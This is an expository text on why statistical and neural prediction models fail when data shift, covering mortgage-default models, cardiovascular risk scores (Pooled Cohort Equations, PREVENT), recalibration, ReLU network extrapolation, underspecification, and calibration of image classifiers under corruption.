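Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and want the same size of loan. Eighty have secure incomes and a 10% chance of default, and twenty have shaky jobs and a 50% chance. A lender who expects to keep the loans interviews everyone and turns the twenty away, so 10% of its borrowers default. A lender who expects to sell the loans gains little from interviewing, because investors cannot verify what the loan officer heard and pay the same price for any loan with the same recorded details. This lender skips the interviews and accepts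 all 100, of whom 18 default (8 of the eighty and 10 of the twenty). A model fitted to the first lender's loans predicts a 10% chance of default for each of the second lender's borrowers, because its data did not record the interviews.

The pattern of errors fits this explanation, since interviews matter most for applicants with poor scores or few documents, and so do interest rates. In 1997 a borrower's credit score and relative loan size explained only 3% of the variation in interest rates, which suggests that lenders set rates largely on other grounds. In 2006 the same two factors explained 50%. Rates for borrowers with the same score also became more alike, especially at low scores. This counts against one rival explanation, that cheaper funding led lenders to knowingly accept riskier borrowers, because those lenders would have charged riskier borrowers more, widening the spread of rates.

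Falling house prices are a stronger rival explanation. Foote and Willen (2017), in *Mortgage-Default Research and the Recent Foreclosure Crisis*, argue that once prices fell, defaults rose much as mortgage researchers expected. A borrower who owes more than the house is worth can't pay off an unaffordable loan by selling, and so is more likely to default. In their view, analysts understood this well but failed to foresee how far prices would fall. The fall in prices is covariate shift for a model that has the borrower's later equity among its inputs. If a model has only the details on the loan application, the relation between those details and default changes, as it did for the hospital that never recorded severity.

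Rajan and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the model the actual change in state house prices over the two years after each loan, which no lender could have known. In the version refitted each year, the error fell from 15.1 to 6.1 points for 2006 loans and from 8.3 to 4.9 for 2005 loans. It barely changed for loans from 2001 to 2004. House prices seem to account for more than half of the error in the worst year, but not for the earlier underprediction, which arose while prices were rising. The remaining 6.1 points may also be partly due to house prices, because prices in some areas fell more steeply than the state average.

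Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, also dispute the securitisation explanation. Using a database that covers all kinds of mortgage, they trained default models on loans from each year between 2004 and 2016 and tested each model on every year. The models also failed badly on loans made after 2008, when the private securitisation that Rajan and colleagues had studied had almost disappeared. Both logistic regression and a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can fit very irregular relations, failed. Kiefer and Mayock think the cause is more general: the same application details lead to different outcomes depending on what later happens to jobs and house prices, and on what borrowers had expected. Their evidence shows that default models can fail without securitisation, but it doesn't rule out securitisation as a cause of the errors between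 2001 and 2006.

### The Pooled Cohort Equations

In 2013 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association introduced the Pooled Cohort Equations, which estimate a person's chance of a first heart attack, stroke or death from coronary heart disease within ten years. The inputs are age, sex, race, cholesterol, blood pressure, blood-pressure treatment, diabetes and smoking. Doctors use the result to decide who should take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. According to the review *Personalized Treatment of Patients with Coronary Artery Disease*, the equations came from long-running American studies of more than 24,000 people aged 40 to 79. They ranked those people fairly well, with C-statistics between 0.71 and 0.82. (The C-statistic is the chance that, of two people, the one who has an event sooner also had the higher predicted risk. Guessing gives 0.5.)

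The equations soon proved inaccurate in later groups of patients. *Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Models and Scores in the Era of Personalized Medicine*, another review, describes the first validation, in 2014, which compared predicted and observed events over five years in people similar to those in the original studies. Predictions matched observed events for people with a predicted ten-year risk below 7.5%, a guideline threshold for treatment, but above that level the equations predicted too many events. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (2025) tested the equations on 298,276 American patients aged 40 to 79 and found substantial overestimation in every racial and ethnic group.

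A 2026 study of 79,497 people in China, *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models*, compared the equations with a score developed for China and with PREVENT, the American Heart Association's newer score. It reports observed events as a share of predicted ones, which gives these ratios of predicted to observed:

| Score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Cohort Equations | 1.54 | 1.18 |
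| China-PAR | 1.22 | 1.93 |
| PREVENT | 0.77 | 0.97 |

The Chinese score overestimated women's risk by more than the American equations did, so a score from the right country can still be wrong for a particular group. The three scores differed mainly in the level of risk they predicted, and they ranked people almost equally well, with C-statistics of 0.68 to 0.69 for men and about 0.74 for women.

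Researchers have offered several explanations for the overestimates. People today may have lower risk than earlier generations with the same readings, for reasons the equations leave out. Volunteers for medical studies also tend to be healthier than other people, so a score tested on them would look too high. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 298,276 American patients came from ordinary medical practice. Studies may also have missed some events, or treatment may have prevented them. *Prediction of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease mortality in a nationally representative cohort* cites earlier work in which statins, operations to open blocked arteries, and better detection of events did not fully account for the gap.

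A 2025 American study, *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, gives statin treatment a larger role in explaining overestimated risk. The Pooled Cohort Equations overestimated risk in the whole group, but among patients who did not take statins their predictions were close to the observed risk, except in the tenth of patients with the highest predictions. The comparison is limited because doctors prescribe statins more readily to patients they are worried about, so the untreated patients' observed risk may be lower than the risk the treated patients would have had without the drug.

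### When the score changes the people it scores

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past economic data are a poor guide to policy, because a new policy changes the behaviour that produced those patterns. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that Lucas was criticising models that already described how an economy changes over time. A more complex model of the same history would face the same objection.

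Mortgage models misjudged risk because investors relied on recorded details to price loans. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) argue that securitisation gave lenders a reason to make loans that looked good on the reported characteristics, even if unreported ones suggested a worse borrower. Relying on the score therefore made loans at any given score riskier.

A heart-disease score has the opposite effect if doctors act on it. Suppose the score correctly predicts a 10% risk without treatment for each of 1,000 people, and 400 of them start taking a statin that cuts the risk by a quarter. The expected number of events is 600 × 0.10 + 400 × 0.075 = 90, so the score appears to overestimate risk by a factor of 1.11. Even if all 1,000 took the drug, the factor would only reach 1.33. On this assumption, statins alone could not explain the ratio of 1.54 for Chinese men, and some other cause, such as a lower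 baseline risk, would have to contribute.

Refitting the score to these 1,000 people would lower its estimate to 9%. That is accurate under current prescribing, but too low for a patient deciding whether to start treatment, whose untreated risk is still 10%. If doctors offered statins only above 9.5%, those using the refitted score would not offer them to this patient, even though the estimate is below the cutoff only because other patients were taking statins.

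### The replacement, and what it predicts

The American Heart Association introduced PREVENT to replace the Pooled Cohort Equations. Its developers used data on more than 6 million people from 25 datasets, according to the review *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*. They left out race, added kidney function, and allowed for the chance that a person dies of something else first. A man who dies of cancer in year three cannot have a heart attack in year seven, so a model that ignores such deaths will predict too many heart attacks.

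In most American tests, PREVENT predicts the level of risk better than the old equations. In *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations*, Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues (2024) found a significant improvement in a sample representing 172.9 million Americans, though they tested only fatal events. In a test on 298,276 patients in ordinary practice, PREVENT's calibration was close to ideal in all racial and ethnic groups.

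But among patients who did not take statins, PREVENT underestimated risk, and the older equations came closer. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* argues that a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin needs to know the patient's risk without the drug. PREVENT's data are more recent, and its estimates are plausibly lower because more of the people in those data were already receiving preventive treatment. Which score is better calibrated therefore depends on whether it is used to predict risk under the care such patients usually receive or risk without treatment.

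A 2026 guideline from the College, the Association and other medical societies recommends PREVENT and also revises the risk thresholds for treatment. Treatment recommendations depend on both the equations and the thresholds. *PREVENT vs PCE thresholds for coronary artery calcium referral* (2026), a Brazilian study, kept the old thresholds and found that PREVENT moved 29.3% of participants into a lower risk category and 0.9% into a higher one. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* applied the revised thresholds to 6,098 Americans and found a more even balance, with 16.4% moving down and 13.1% moving up. The share recommended a statin fell from 55.2% to 50.4%. Of those who lost the recommendation, 4.9% had a heart attack or another such event over about ten years, compared with 6.0% of all participants, so their risk was not much below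 average.

### More old data, or a little new data

Ten million more loans from the lender who interviewed everyone would give a very precise estimate of its borrowers' 10% default rate, but no information about the twenty applicants it turned away. Similarly, a larger sample from the original heart studies would give a better estimate of risk in those years, under the treatment used then. Rajan and colleagues warn that a longer history can even make predictions worse by mixing loans from different regimes. Newer data did help in their study, where adding loans from 2001 to 2005 cut the error for 2006 loans from 25.5 to 15.1 points. Kiefer and Mayock found that training on a mix of good and bad economic years generally made logistic regression more stable but did little for the random forest.

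Recalibration uses a sample from the new population to adjust an existing score instead of building another. In their review of the Pooled Cohort Equations and older heart scores, Damen, Pajouheshnia and colleagues (2019) describe mounting evidence that such local tailoring is often necessary. A common method works on the log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p):

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

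Changing a moves all predictions up or down together, and changing b spreads them out or draws them closer together. Estimating the overall level takes little data. If a score predicts 92 heart attacks in a town and 60 occur, the ratio of observed to predicted is 0.65, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.82. This estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show that the score overestimates risk in that town.

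Multiplying every prediction by one number can correct the total but leave the prediction for each group wrong. Suppose 800 people have a predicted and actual risk of 5%, while another 200 have a predicted risk of 15% and an actual risk of 10%, similar to the pattern in the 2014 validation. The score predicts 70 events, but 60 occur. Multiplying by 60/70 corrects the total, but it lowers the first group's predicted risk to 4.3%, which is too low, and the second's to 12.9%, which is too high. Using both numbers in the formula, with a = −1.13 and b = 0.62, gives each group its correct risk. Estimating b takes more data, because the sample must contain enough events at both high and low predicted risks.

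As long as b is positive, the formula never changes the order in which a score ranks people. This makes it a reasonable repair for the Pooled Cohort Equations, which rank patients about as well as PREVENT does, but it would have helped the mortgage model much less. Rajan and colleagues regressed actual defaults on the model's predictions for the new loans, which is close to recalibrating it with perfect hindsight. A measure of fit fell from 7% in the original data to about 3% for 2001 loans and 1% for 2006 loans. Recalibration could have corrected the average prediction, but the scores had lost most of their power to separate good borrowers from bad. A single curve also cannot fix an error that differs between groups with the same score. Borrowers with and without documents would each need their own adjustment, and a lender would have to know in advance that documents had become important.

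The new sample also takes time to collect. A lender must wait two years to learn whether a loan has defaulted within 24 months, so the refitted model that Rajan and colleagues tested on 2006 loans used information that no lender had in 2006. A sample for ten-year heart-disease risk takes ten years to collect, unless researchers settle for a shorter follow-up and assume the rest of the decade will follow the same pattern. Doctors may be treating patients differently by the end of those ten years.

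## Neural networks far from their training data

A neural network can follow the van's curved risk, which a straight line can't. A network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. For this function, many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. With one input and one layer of such units, the output is a chain of straight segments with at most one corner per unit. Enough short segments can follow any smooth curve closely within the range of the data.

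Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted x² with small ReLU networks on points evenly spaced between −3 and 3. The error was 0.399 with 5 points and 0.052 with 150. The number of corners hardly changed, so the error fell mostly because the corners were better placed. Beyond the outermost point, no data require another corner, and the network extends its last segment. The van's true curve has a slope of 2 at x = 1, where the records end, so a well-fitted ReLU network would continue roughly along 2x − 1. At x = 3 it would predict a harm of about 5, closer than the straight line's 2.83 but still far below the true value of 9.

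Other nonlinear functions continue the curve differently. Rocha and colleagues also tried a network with the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends. It fitted x² almost exactly between −3 and 3, then flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. With GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU that is standard in language models, the output kept growing in a straight line on both sides. At x = 200 it was about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000. All these networks fitted the curve well within the range of the training data, so their different outputs outside it come from inductive bias.

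### Many functions that fit equally well

The sine curve and the first five terms of its Taylor series, a ninth-degree polynomial, differ by less than 0.01 everywhere between −π and π. At 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) proves that when noise hides such a small difference, no test on data from the training range can tell the two functions apart. The paper's remedy is to give the network sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x, so that distant values of x produce inputs within the range covered in training, but this requires knowing in advance that the process repeats.

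D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the training distribution kept back for testing. This can happen even when one of the candidate models is correct. Their simplest example forecasts an epidemic with the same equations that generated the data. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the daily rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. The early data determine only this difference. Growth of 0.2 a day fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1. In the first case 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second 1.5%. In their simulations,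 the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting procedure started.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which sets random choices such as the starting weights. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones. In another test, two copies disagreed on about 51% of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, compared with about 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

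The same researchers also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and compared the calibration of two copies' stated probabilities. Calibration was nearly identical for the four types of camera in the training data but clearly different for a fifth type. A clinic that tested both copies on its old cameras could not have known which one to use with the new camera.

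The van company's straight line, by contrast, misses by almost the same amount in every sample. D'Amour and colleagues similarly argue that a structural mismatch between the training data and the intended use, the usual explanation for failures outside the training data, does not fully explain them. Mismatch alone would give two identically trained models the same defects, but underspecified models have different ones. Ensembles are based on the idea that this disagreement can serve as a warning.

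### Confidence that rises along a ray

A classifier computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula. With two classes, the probability of the first is 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the first score minus the second. Suppose a ReLU network classifies the van's collisions as serious or minor, and the gap follows the line 2x − 1 beyond the training data.

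| x | Gap between scores | Stated probability of "serious" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 3 | 95% |
| 3 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 5 | 9 | 99.99% |

The training data include no collisions beyond x = 1. The probability rises there only because the last segment slopes upwards. Fast collisions are probably serious, but if the last segment had sloped downwards, along 1 − 2x, the same calculation would have given "minor" a probability of 99.99% at x = 5.

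Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in practically every ReLU classifier. Take any input x, which may be a long list of numbers, and multiply all of them by a growing factor α. The input then moves outwards along a ray. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the score of class k is a linear formula, vₖ·x + aₖ. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are only finitely many, the ray must eventually stay in a single region for good. From there on, the score of class k is

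α (vₖ·x) + aₖ

The class with the largest vₖ·x leads every other class by a margin that grows in proportion to α, so its softmax probability tends to 1 as α increases. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical weights v in the same region, and that the ray does not point in one of the rare directions where two classes tie.

Developers often reduce an overconfident classifier's confidence by dividing all its scores by a constant. The classifier still becomes overconfident, but farther from its training data. If the van classifier's gap were divided by 10, the stated probability would still reach 99.99%, at x = 45.5 instead of x = 5.

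Hein and colleagues checked the theorem on networks trained on four image datasets. They multiplied images of random noise by larger and larger factors until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for the network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for the others. They also trained networks to give low confidence on noise. This raised the median factor from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but on a similar set with 100 classes it stayed at 9.9.

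Most of these scaled inputs were no longer valid images, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore does not apply directly to images. It is more relevant to inputs such as time, which have no upper limit. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends it to models that predict the course of a disease from a brain scan and a date. The paper reports that, on synthetic and real data, predictions already reach their limiting behaviour a few years beyond the observed time points.

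One remedy bases the model's confidence on how common an input's internal features were in training. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting the responses of single cells, relies on an earlier theorem about this approach. As an input moves outward along almost any ray, a ReLU network's features grow without limit. This growth makes softmax certain, but under mild conditions it also drives the features' estimated density to zero. The evidence that a density-based model assigns to its prediction then falls to zero too, leaving the model uncertain.

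### Drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found the opposite pattern in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. As images became less like the training data, the networks' outputs moved towards a single value, regardless of the image. This value was often close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the fixed output that gives the lowest average loss on the training data. Loss is the penalty for prediction errors, which training is designed to minimise.

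The constant prediction depends on the loss. For the usual classification loss, it is the frequency of each class in the training data, so ten equally common classes get 10% each. For squared error, it is the mean training outcome. If a network predicts both a mean and a standard deviation, they are the mean and standard deviation of all the training outcomes.

Kang and colleagues tested eight datasets. The shifts included photographs with added noise, sketches shown to networks trained on photographs, skin images from patients in other countries, and product reviews by new reviewers. To measure how far each test set was from the training data, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. The more easily the classifier separated them, the closer the network's outputs were to the constant. The pattern held for three kinds of loss and two widely used types of network.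 The evidence from the reviews is weaker because the researchers kept only reviews the model had misclassified, in order to strengthen the shift. A network tends to be less confident when it is wrong, so that selection could by itself produce some of the drift toward the constant.

In the networks that predict a standard deviation, the predicted value rose as the inputs became less familiar. A general shrinking of outputs on unfamiliar inputs would not cause this rise. It would be a simpler explanation for an ordinary classifier with balanced classes, because softmax turns smaller scores into more even probabilities.

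Kang and colleagues explain this in two parts. First, after training, each layer's weights respond mainly to the few directions in which the features of training images lie. An unfamiliar image's features lie partly outside those directions, so multiplying them by the weights gives smaller numbers. This shrinkage accumulates from layer to layer, until the last layers receive little that depends on the image and the output comes mostly from the biases. Second, when Kang and colleagues calculated what a network would return if the signal at a late layer were zero, the result was close to the optimal constant.

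*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) gives a compatible account, in which a prediction is the sum of many small corrections made during training. Each correction depends on how similar the new input is to the training examples in its effect on the network's weights. An input that resembles none of them in this way receives only weak or ambiguous corrections. This fits the idea of a fading signal but doesn't explain why the remaining output should be the optimal constant.

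The drift has exceptions. Adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool the network, produced larger features than ordinary images and pushed the outputs away from the constant. In a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, blurring the photographs moved the estimates towards the constant, but adding specks moved them away from it, towards higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network used rough skin texture as a sign of wrinkles. Similarly, a model of risk would raise its estimate if an irrelevant pattern resembled a sign of danger, and lower it if the pattern resembled a sign of safety.

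### Larger inputs and stranger inputs

Hein's result and Kang's both fit the formula v·x + a, in which only the first term depends on the input. When Hein and colleagues multiplied an input by a large factor, the first term grew until it dominated. Kang and colleagues replaced a familiar image with a strange one of roughly the same size, and the first term shrank, leaving the constant. This is only a summary, because v and a change from region to region. Multiplying the pixel values of one of those strange images by a large enough number would make a plain ReLU classifier almost certain again.

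Hein and colleagues' measurements show both effects. Their CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 95% on its test images, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 74% on photographs of classrooms. The fall is in the direction that Kang and colleagues describe, but confidence remained well above the constant, which is 10% for ten equally common classes. On noise images that the researchers had adjusted slightly to raise the network's confidence, the average was 100%.

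Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of network. They expect outputs to diverge in regression networks with few inputs and no normalisation, and to settle near a constant in networks with many inputs and normalisation layers. Normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside a network to a standard range, cannot be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues found similar trends in networks without them.

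Whether a neural network's output grows without limit far from its training data may depend on how many components each input has. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that some training sets cause this growth in the average output of a very wide ReLU network. The proof uses training inputs that all point in broadly similar directions. Such a training set would rarely occur by chance when inputs have thousands of components, because most pairs of inputs are then nearly at right angles.

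They also prove that a single layer of layer normalisation prevents the growth. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying the input by a thousand makes little difference to the layers that follow. If an infinitely wide network has at least one such layer, its output, averaged over random starting weights, stays below a finite bound however far the input is from the training data.

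To see whether layer normalisation helps in practice, Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on small proteins to predict a measure of structural difference, then tested them on proteins with a larger surface area. Networks with layer normalisation explained about 60% of the variation among small proteins and 50% among large ones. The network without it explained 58% and 31%, and made more extreme predictions.

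But a bounded prediction can still be badly wrong. On a simulated quadratic curve, the networks with layer normalisation levelled off soon after the data ended, while the plain network continued in a straight line. If the van company's network levelled off near the last recorded harm, it would predict about 1 at x = 3, which is further below the true 9 than the plain network's prediction of 5. The same prediction would be correct if the van were already a total loss at x = 1. A bound doesn't prevent overconfidence either, because a classifier whose scores never differ by more than 9 can still assign a probability of 99.99%. Ziomek and colleagues don't claim to have solved extrapolation, and they note that continuing a trend is sometimes right.

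### What the drift does to a stated risk

Suppose a network estimates from a van's camera whether the next manoeuvre will cause damage, and 99% of the manoeuvres in its training data were harmless. The optimal constant prediction is then a 1% risk. If the camera shows a flooded road unlike anything in the data and the output moves all the way to that constant, the estimated risk will be about 1%, whether the true risk is 0.1% or 60%. Kang and colleagues describe the constant as typically uncertain, which is true when the classes are evenly balanced, but here it amounts to 99% confidence that the manoeuvre is harmless.

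If the developers instead train on equal numbers of harmful and harmless manoeuvres, the constant is 50%. That could be a useful warning on the flooded road, but the network also overstates the risk of ordinary manoeuvres. The usual correction multiplies the predicted odds of harm by the ratio of the true odds to the training odds, which here is 1/99. This corrects the estimates for ordinary manoeuvres, but it also lowers the estimate for the flooded road from 50% back to 1%.

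The 1% also depends on the biases settling at the overall frequency of harm, which training does not guarantee. In the simplified network that Kang and colleagues analysed mathematically, the final bias depends only on the training examples closest to the boundary between the two classes. It matches the optimal constant if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset. When harms are rare, the examples near the boundary could easily include a larger share of harmful cases, and the predicted risk would then drift towards a value above 1%.

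A network that predicts both the size of the harm and a standard deviation would give some warning, but it might not be enough. Suppose the company trains one on camera footage of the collisions between x = 0 and x = 1, where the average harm is 0.33 with a standard deviation of about 0.31. For a strange and much faster collision at x = 3, full drift gives a 95% range of 0.33 ± 0.62, because the stated uncertainty widens only to the spread of the outcomes in the training data. That range is about three times as wide as the range of ±0.2 for a familiar speed, but the true average harm at x = 3 is 9.

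Kang and colleagues used the drift to make a network abstain. In their experiment, naming the correct class of an image earned 1 point, naming a wrong one cost 4, and abstaining scored 0. They trained one network to predict the reward of each option. Averaged over all the training images, naming any particular one of ten classes earns

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

As the images became noisier, the predicted rewards drifted towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so the network abstained more often. An ordinary classifier trained only to name the class almost never abstained. Across four sets of images, the two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward-predicting network's advantage grew as the shift increased. This advantage was large compared with the network's shortfall from an ideal rule calibrated on the shifted images. Kang and colleagues do not present reward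 prediction as the best way to make a classifier abstain.

The network abstained because guesses in its training data had a negative average reward, but real actions can have a positive one. Suppose 99% of manoeuvres earn 1 point, the other 1% lose L points, and stopping scores 0. The average reward of a manoeuvre is 0.99 − 0.01 × L, which is positive whenever L is below 99. If L is 1,000, the average is −9.01, and drift on the flooded road leads the van to stop. If L is 50, the average is +0.49, and drift leads the van to continue, even if the flood makes damage more likely than not. A cautious response to strange scenes therefore depends on the rewards that the developers choose and on how often harm occurs in the training data.

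### A Gaussian process and its kernel

A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose uncertainty grows as the input moves away from the data. It treats the unknown harms at different speeds as random quantities with a joint normal distribution. A formula called the kernel states how strongly the harms at any two speeds are related. A common choice gives a correlation of

ρ = e^(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where d is the difference between the two speeds and ℓ, the length scale, sets how quickly the relation fades.

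Suppose the model predicts a harm of 0 at every speed x before it sees any records, with a standard deviation of s, and the length scale ℓ is 0.5. It is then given one exact record, a harm of 1 at x = 1. At a distance d from that record, the estimate equals ρ, the correlation between harms at speeds d apart, and its standard deviation is s × √(1 − ρ²). At x = 1.5, the estimate is 0.61 and the standard deviation is 0.80s. At x = 3, ρ is 0.0003, so the estimate is practically 0 and the standard deviation is practically s again.

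The estimate at x = 3 is worse than the straight line's, but it comes with a large uncertainty. Whether that uncertainty is large enough depends on s. With s = 5, the 95% interval is 0 ± 9.8, which contains the true harm of 9. With s = 1, a natural choice for an analyst who has seen only harms between 0 and 1, the interval is 0 ± 1.96, which excludes it. The kernel matters too. With a kernel that allows only straight lines, the Gaussian process becomes the Bayesian line fitted to the van's records, whose narrow interval also excludes the true harm.

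Very wide neural networks are closely related to Gaussian processes. Ziomek and colleagues build on earlier work showing that the average prediction of a trained, infinitely wide network equals the central estimate of a Gaussian process whose kernel is set by the network's design. The Gaussian process also gives a standard deviation, which ordinary training does not produce.

Classifiers whose kernel fades with distance can err in the other direction. Hein and colleagues proved that, for one such design, the class probabilities approach equal values far from every training example. With two classes, this classifier would give the flooded road a 50% risk even though 99% of the training manoeuvres were harmless, while a network whose output had drifted to its optimal constant would give 1%.

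Distance from the training data can also be a poor guide to which answers the data leave undetermined. Rocha and colleagues describe a wave pattern whose frequency changes with distance from the centre. Once a model has recovered the exact rule, the training data determine the answers at 56.3% of the distant test points. Methods that measure distance marked these points as the most uncertain, and ensembles of neural networks were confidently wrong on them. This is a single example that the researchers designed themselves, but it shows that a wide uncertainty interval far from the data can be unnecessary if the rule is known.

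### What misspecification theory still explains

A ReLU network with a limited number of units is still misspecified for x², because it can only approximate the curve with a finite number of straight segments. Within the range of the training data, the error may be too small to notice, but outside that range it grows without limit. Like the straight line, the network underestimates the harm if the true curve keeps bending upwards.

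A network that can represent the true function extrapolates correctly if the training data also single out that function. Rocha and colleagues, who separate these two requirements, point out that a ReLU network can represent |x| exactly, and they report that training on an interval around its corner gives almost no error outside that interval. A network with enough units can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if the data cover only three of them, it won't predict the other forty-seven. Rocha and colleagues also argue that failures to extrapolate show which functions a network can represent. The epidemic example limits that claim, since its equations were exactly right and the forecasts still failed for lack of data.

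The classical theory provides much less information about which of many equally good functions training will return. White's result on misspecified maximum likelihood assumes a single best value of the parameters. A large network can have a vast number of parameter settings that fit the training distribution equally well and whose predictions differ only outside it, so the theory does not identify one pseudo-true parameter. The sandwich formula in its usual form also fails if the parameters can change in some direction without changing the fit, because it uses the inverse of the matrix A, which does not exist in that case.

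The trained network therefore depends on the training procedure as well as on the model family and the data. Ziomek and colleagues show that some weight settings of a network with layer normalisation can minimise the training loss and still give outputs that grow without bound. Their guarantee of bounded outputs holds because it assumes gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps from a random start and does not end at those settings in the very wide networks they analyse. A theory based only on how well each setting fits the data cannot distinguish those settings from the ones gradient descent reaches.

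*Into the danger zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) uses assumptions about the true function to derive how far beyond the training range a polynomial or neural network can extrapolate stably. The distance depends on how smooth the function is, and within that distance the guarantees hold for any distribution of new inputs. The paper focuses on functions so smooth that their behaviour near one point constrains their behaviour elsewhere. The harm to the van is not such a function if it abruptly stops rising at the speed that destroys the van.

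## Image classifiers under increasing shift

Researchers can blur a photograph by different amounts without changing its correct label. This lets them increase the distributional shift gradually and measure an image classifier's accuracy and confidence at each level. Confidence is the probability the classifier gives to the class it chooses. In most experiments, confidence falls more slowly than accuracy, so the classifier's stated uncertainty rises more slowly than its error rate.

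### Temperature scaling

Neural networks can be overconfident even on ordinary test images. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A five-layer network with a 1990s design had an expected calibration error of 4.9%. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its calibration error was 16.5% because its average confidence was far above its accuracy.

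The training loss helps to explain this, because it penalises a network for giving the correct class a low probability. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. In one of Guo and colleagues' training runs, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the predicted probabilities got worse. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026), Xie, Tang and colleagues found the same pattern in newer networks. When they trained a standard network for 200 passes through the data, calibration was best at about pass 60. To correct this, they keep a copy of the network from that stage and penalise the final network when its predictions differ from the copy's.

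Guo and colleagues' own, simpler remedy, temperature scaling, divides all of a trained network's scores by one number T, the temperature, before softmax turns them into probabilities. The developer picks the T that makes the correct labels of some held-out images most probable. With two classes and a gap of 3 between their scores, the network gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 95%, and T = 2 lowers this to 82%. The order of the classes doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. A correction with thousands of adjustable numbers overfitted the held-out images and raised the error to 25.5%.

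The method assumes that the held-out images and the future ones come from the same distribution. Suppose T = 2 is correct for clean photographs because predictions with a gap of 3 are right 82% of the time. If predictions with the same gap are right only 65% of the time on blurred photographs, the correct temperature for those is nearly 5, which can't be estimated from the clean photographs.

### Eighty versions of the same test

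In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether calibration on clean images carries over to damaged ones. They took classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and applied 16 kinds of damage to the test images, such as blur, at five intensities each, which gave 80 damaged versions of each test set. They compared seven methods, four of which appear below. Dropout averages the predictions of many runs, each with random units in the network switched off. The ensemble averages the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starts.

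| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

The figures are expected calibration errors across the 80 damaged versions. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the damage increased, whichever method the researchers used. Temperature scaling still helped on these images, but the scaled models' calibration error grew quickly with the damage. When Ovadia and colleagues scrambled some of the inputs in a different task, predicting clicks on advertisements, temperature scaling made the model's Brier score worse.

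These results are compatible with Kang and colleagues' finding that a network's outputs move towards a constant as images become less like its training data. Confidence falls on damaged images, but accuracy usually falls further, which leaves the classifier overconfident. An overconfident classifier understates the risk of cancer when it calls a skin lesion harmless and overstates it when it calls the lesion malignant.

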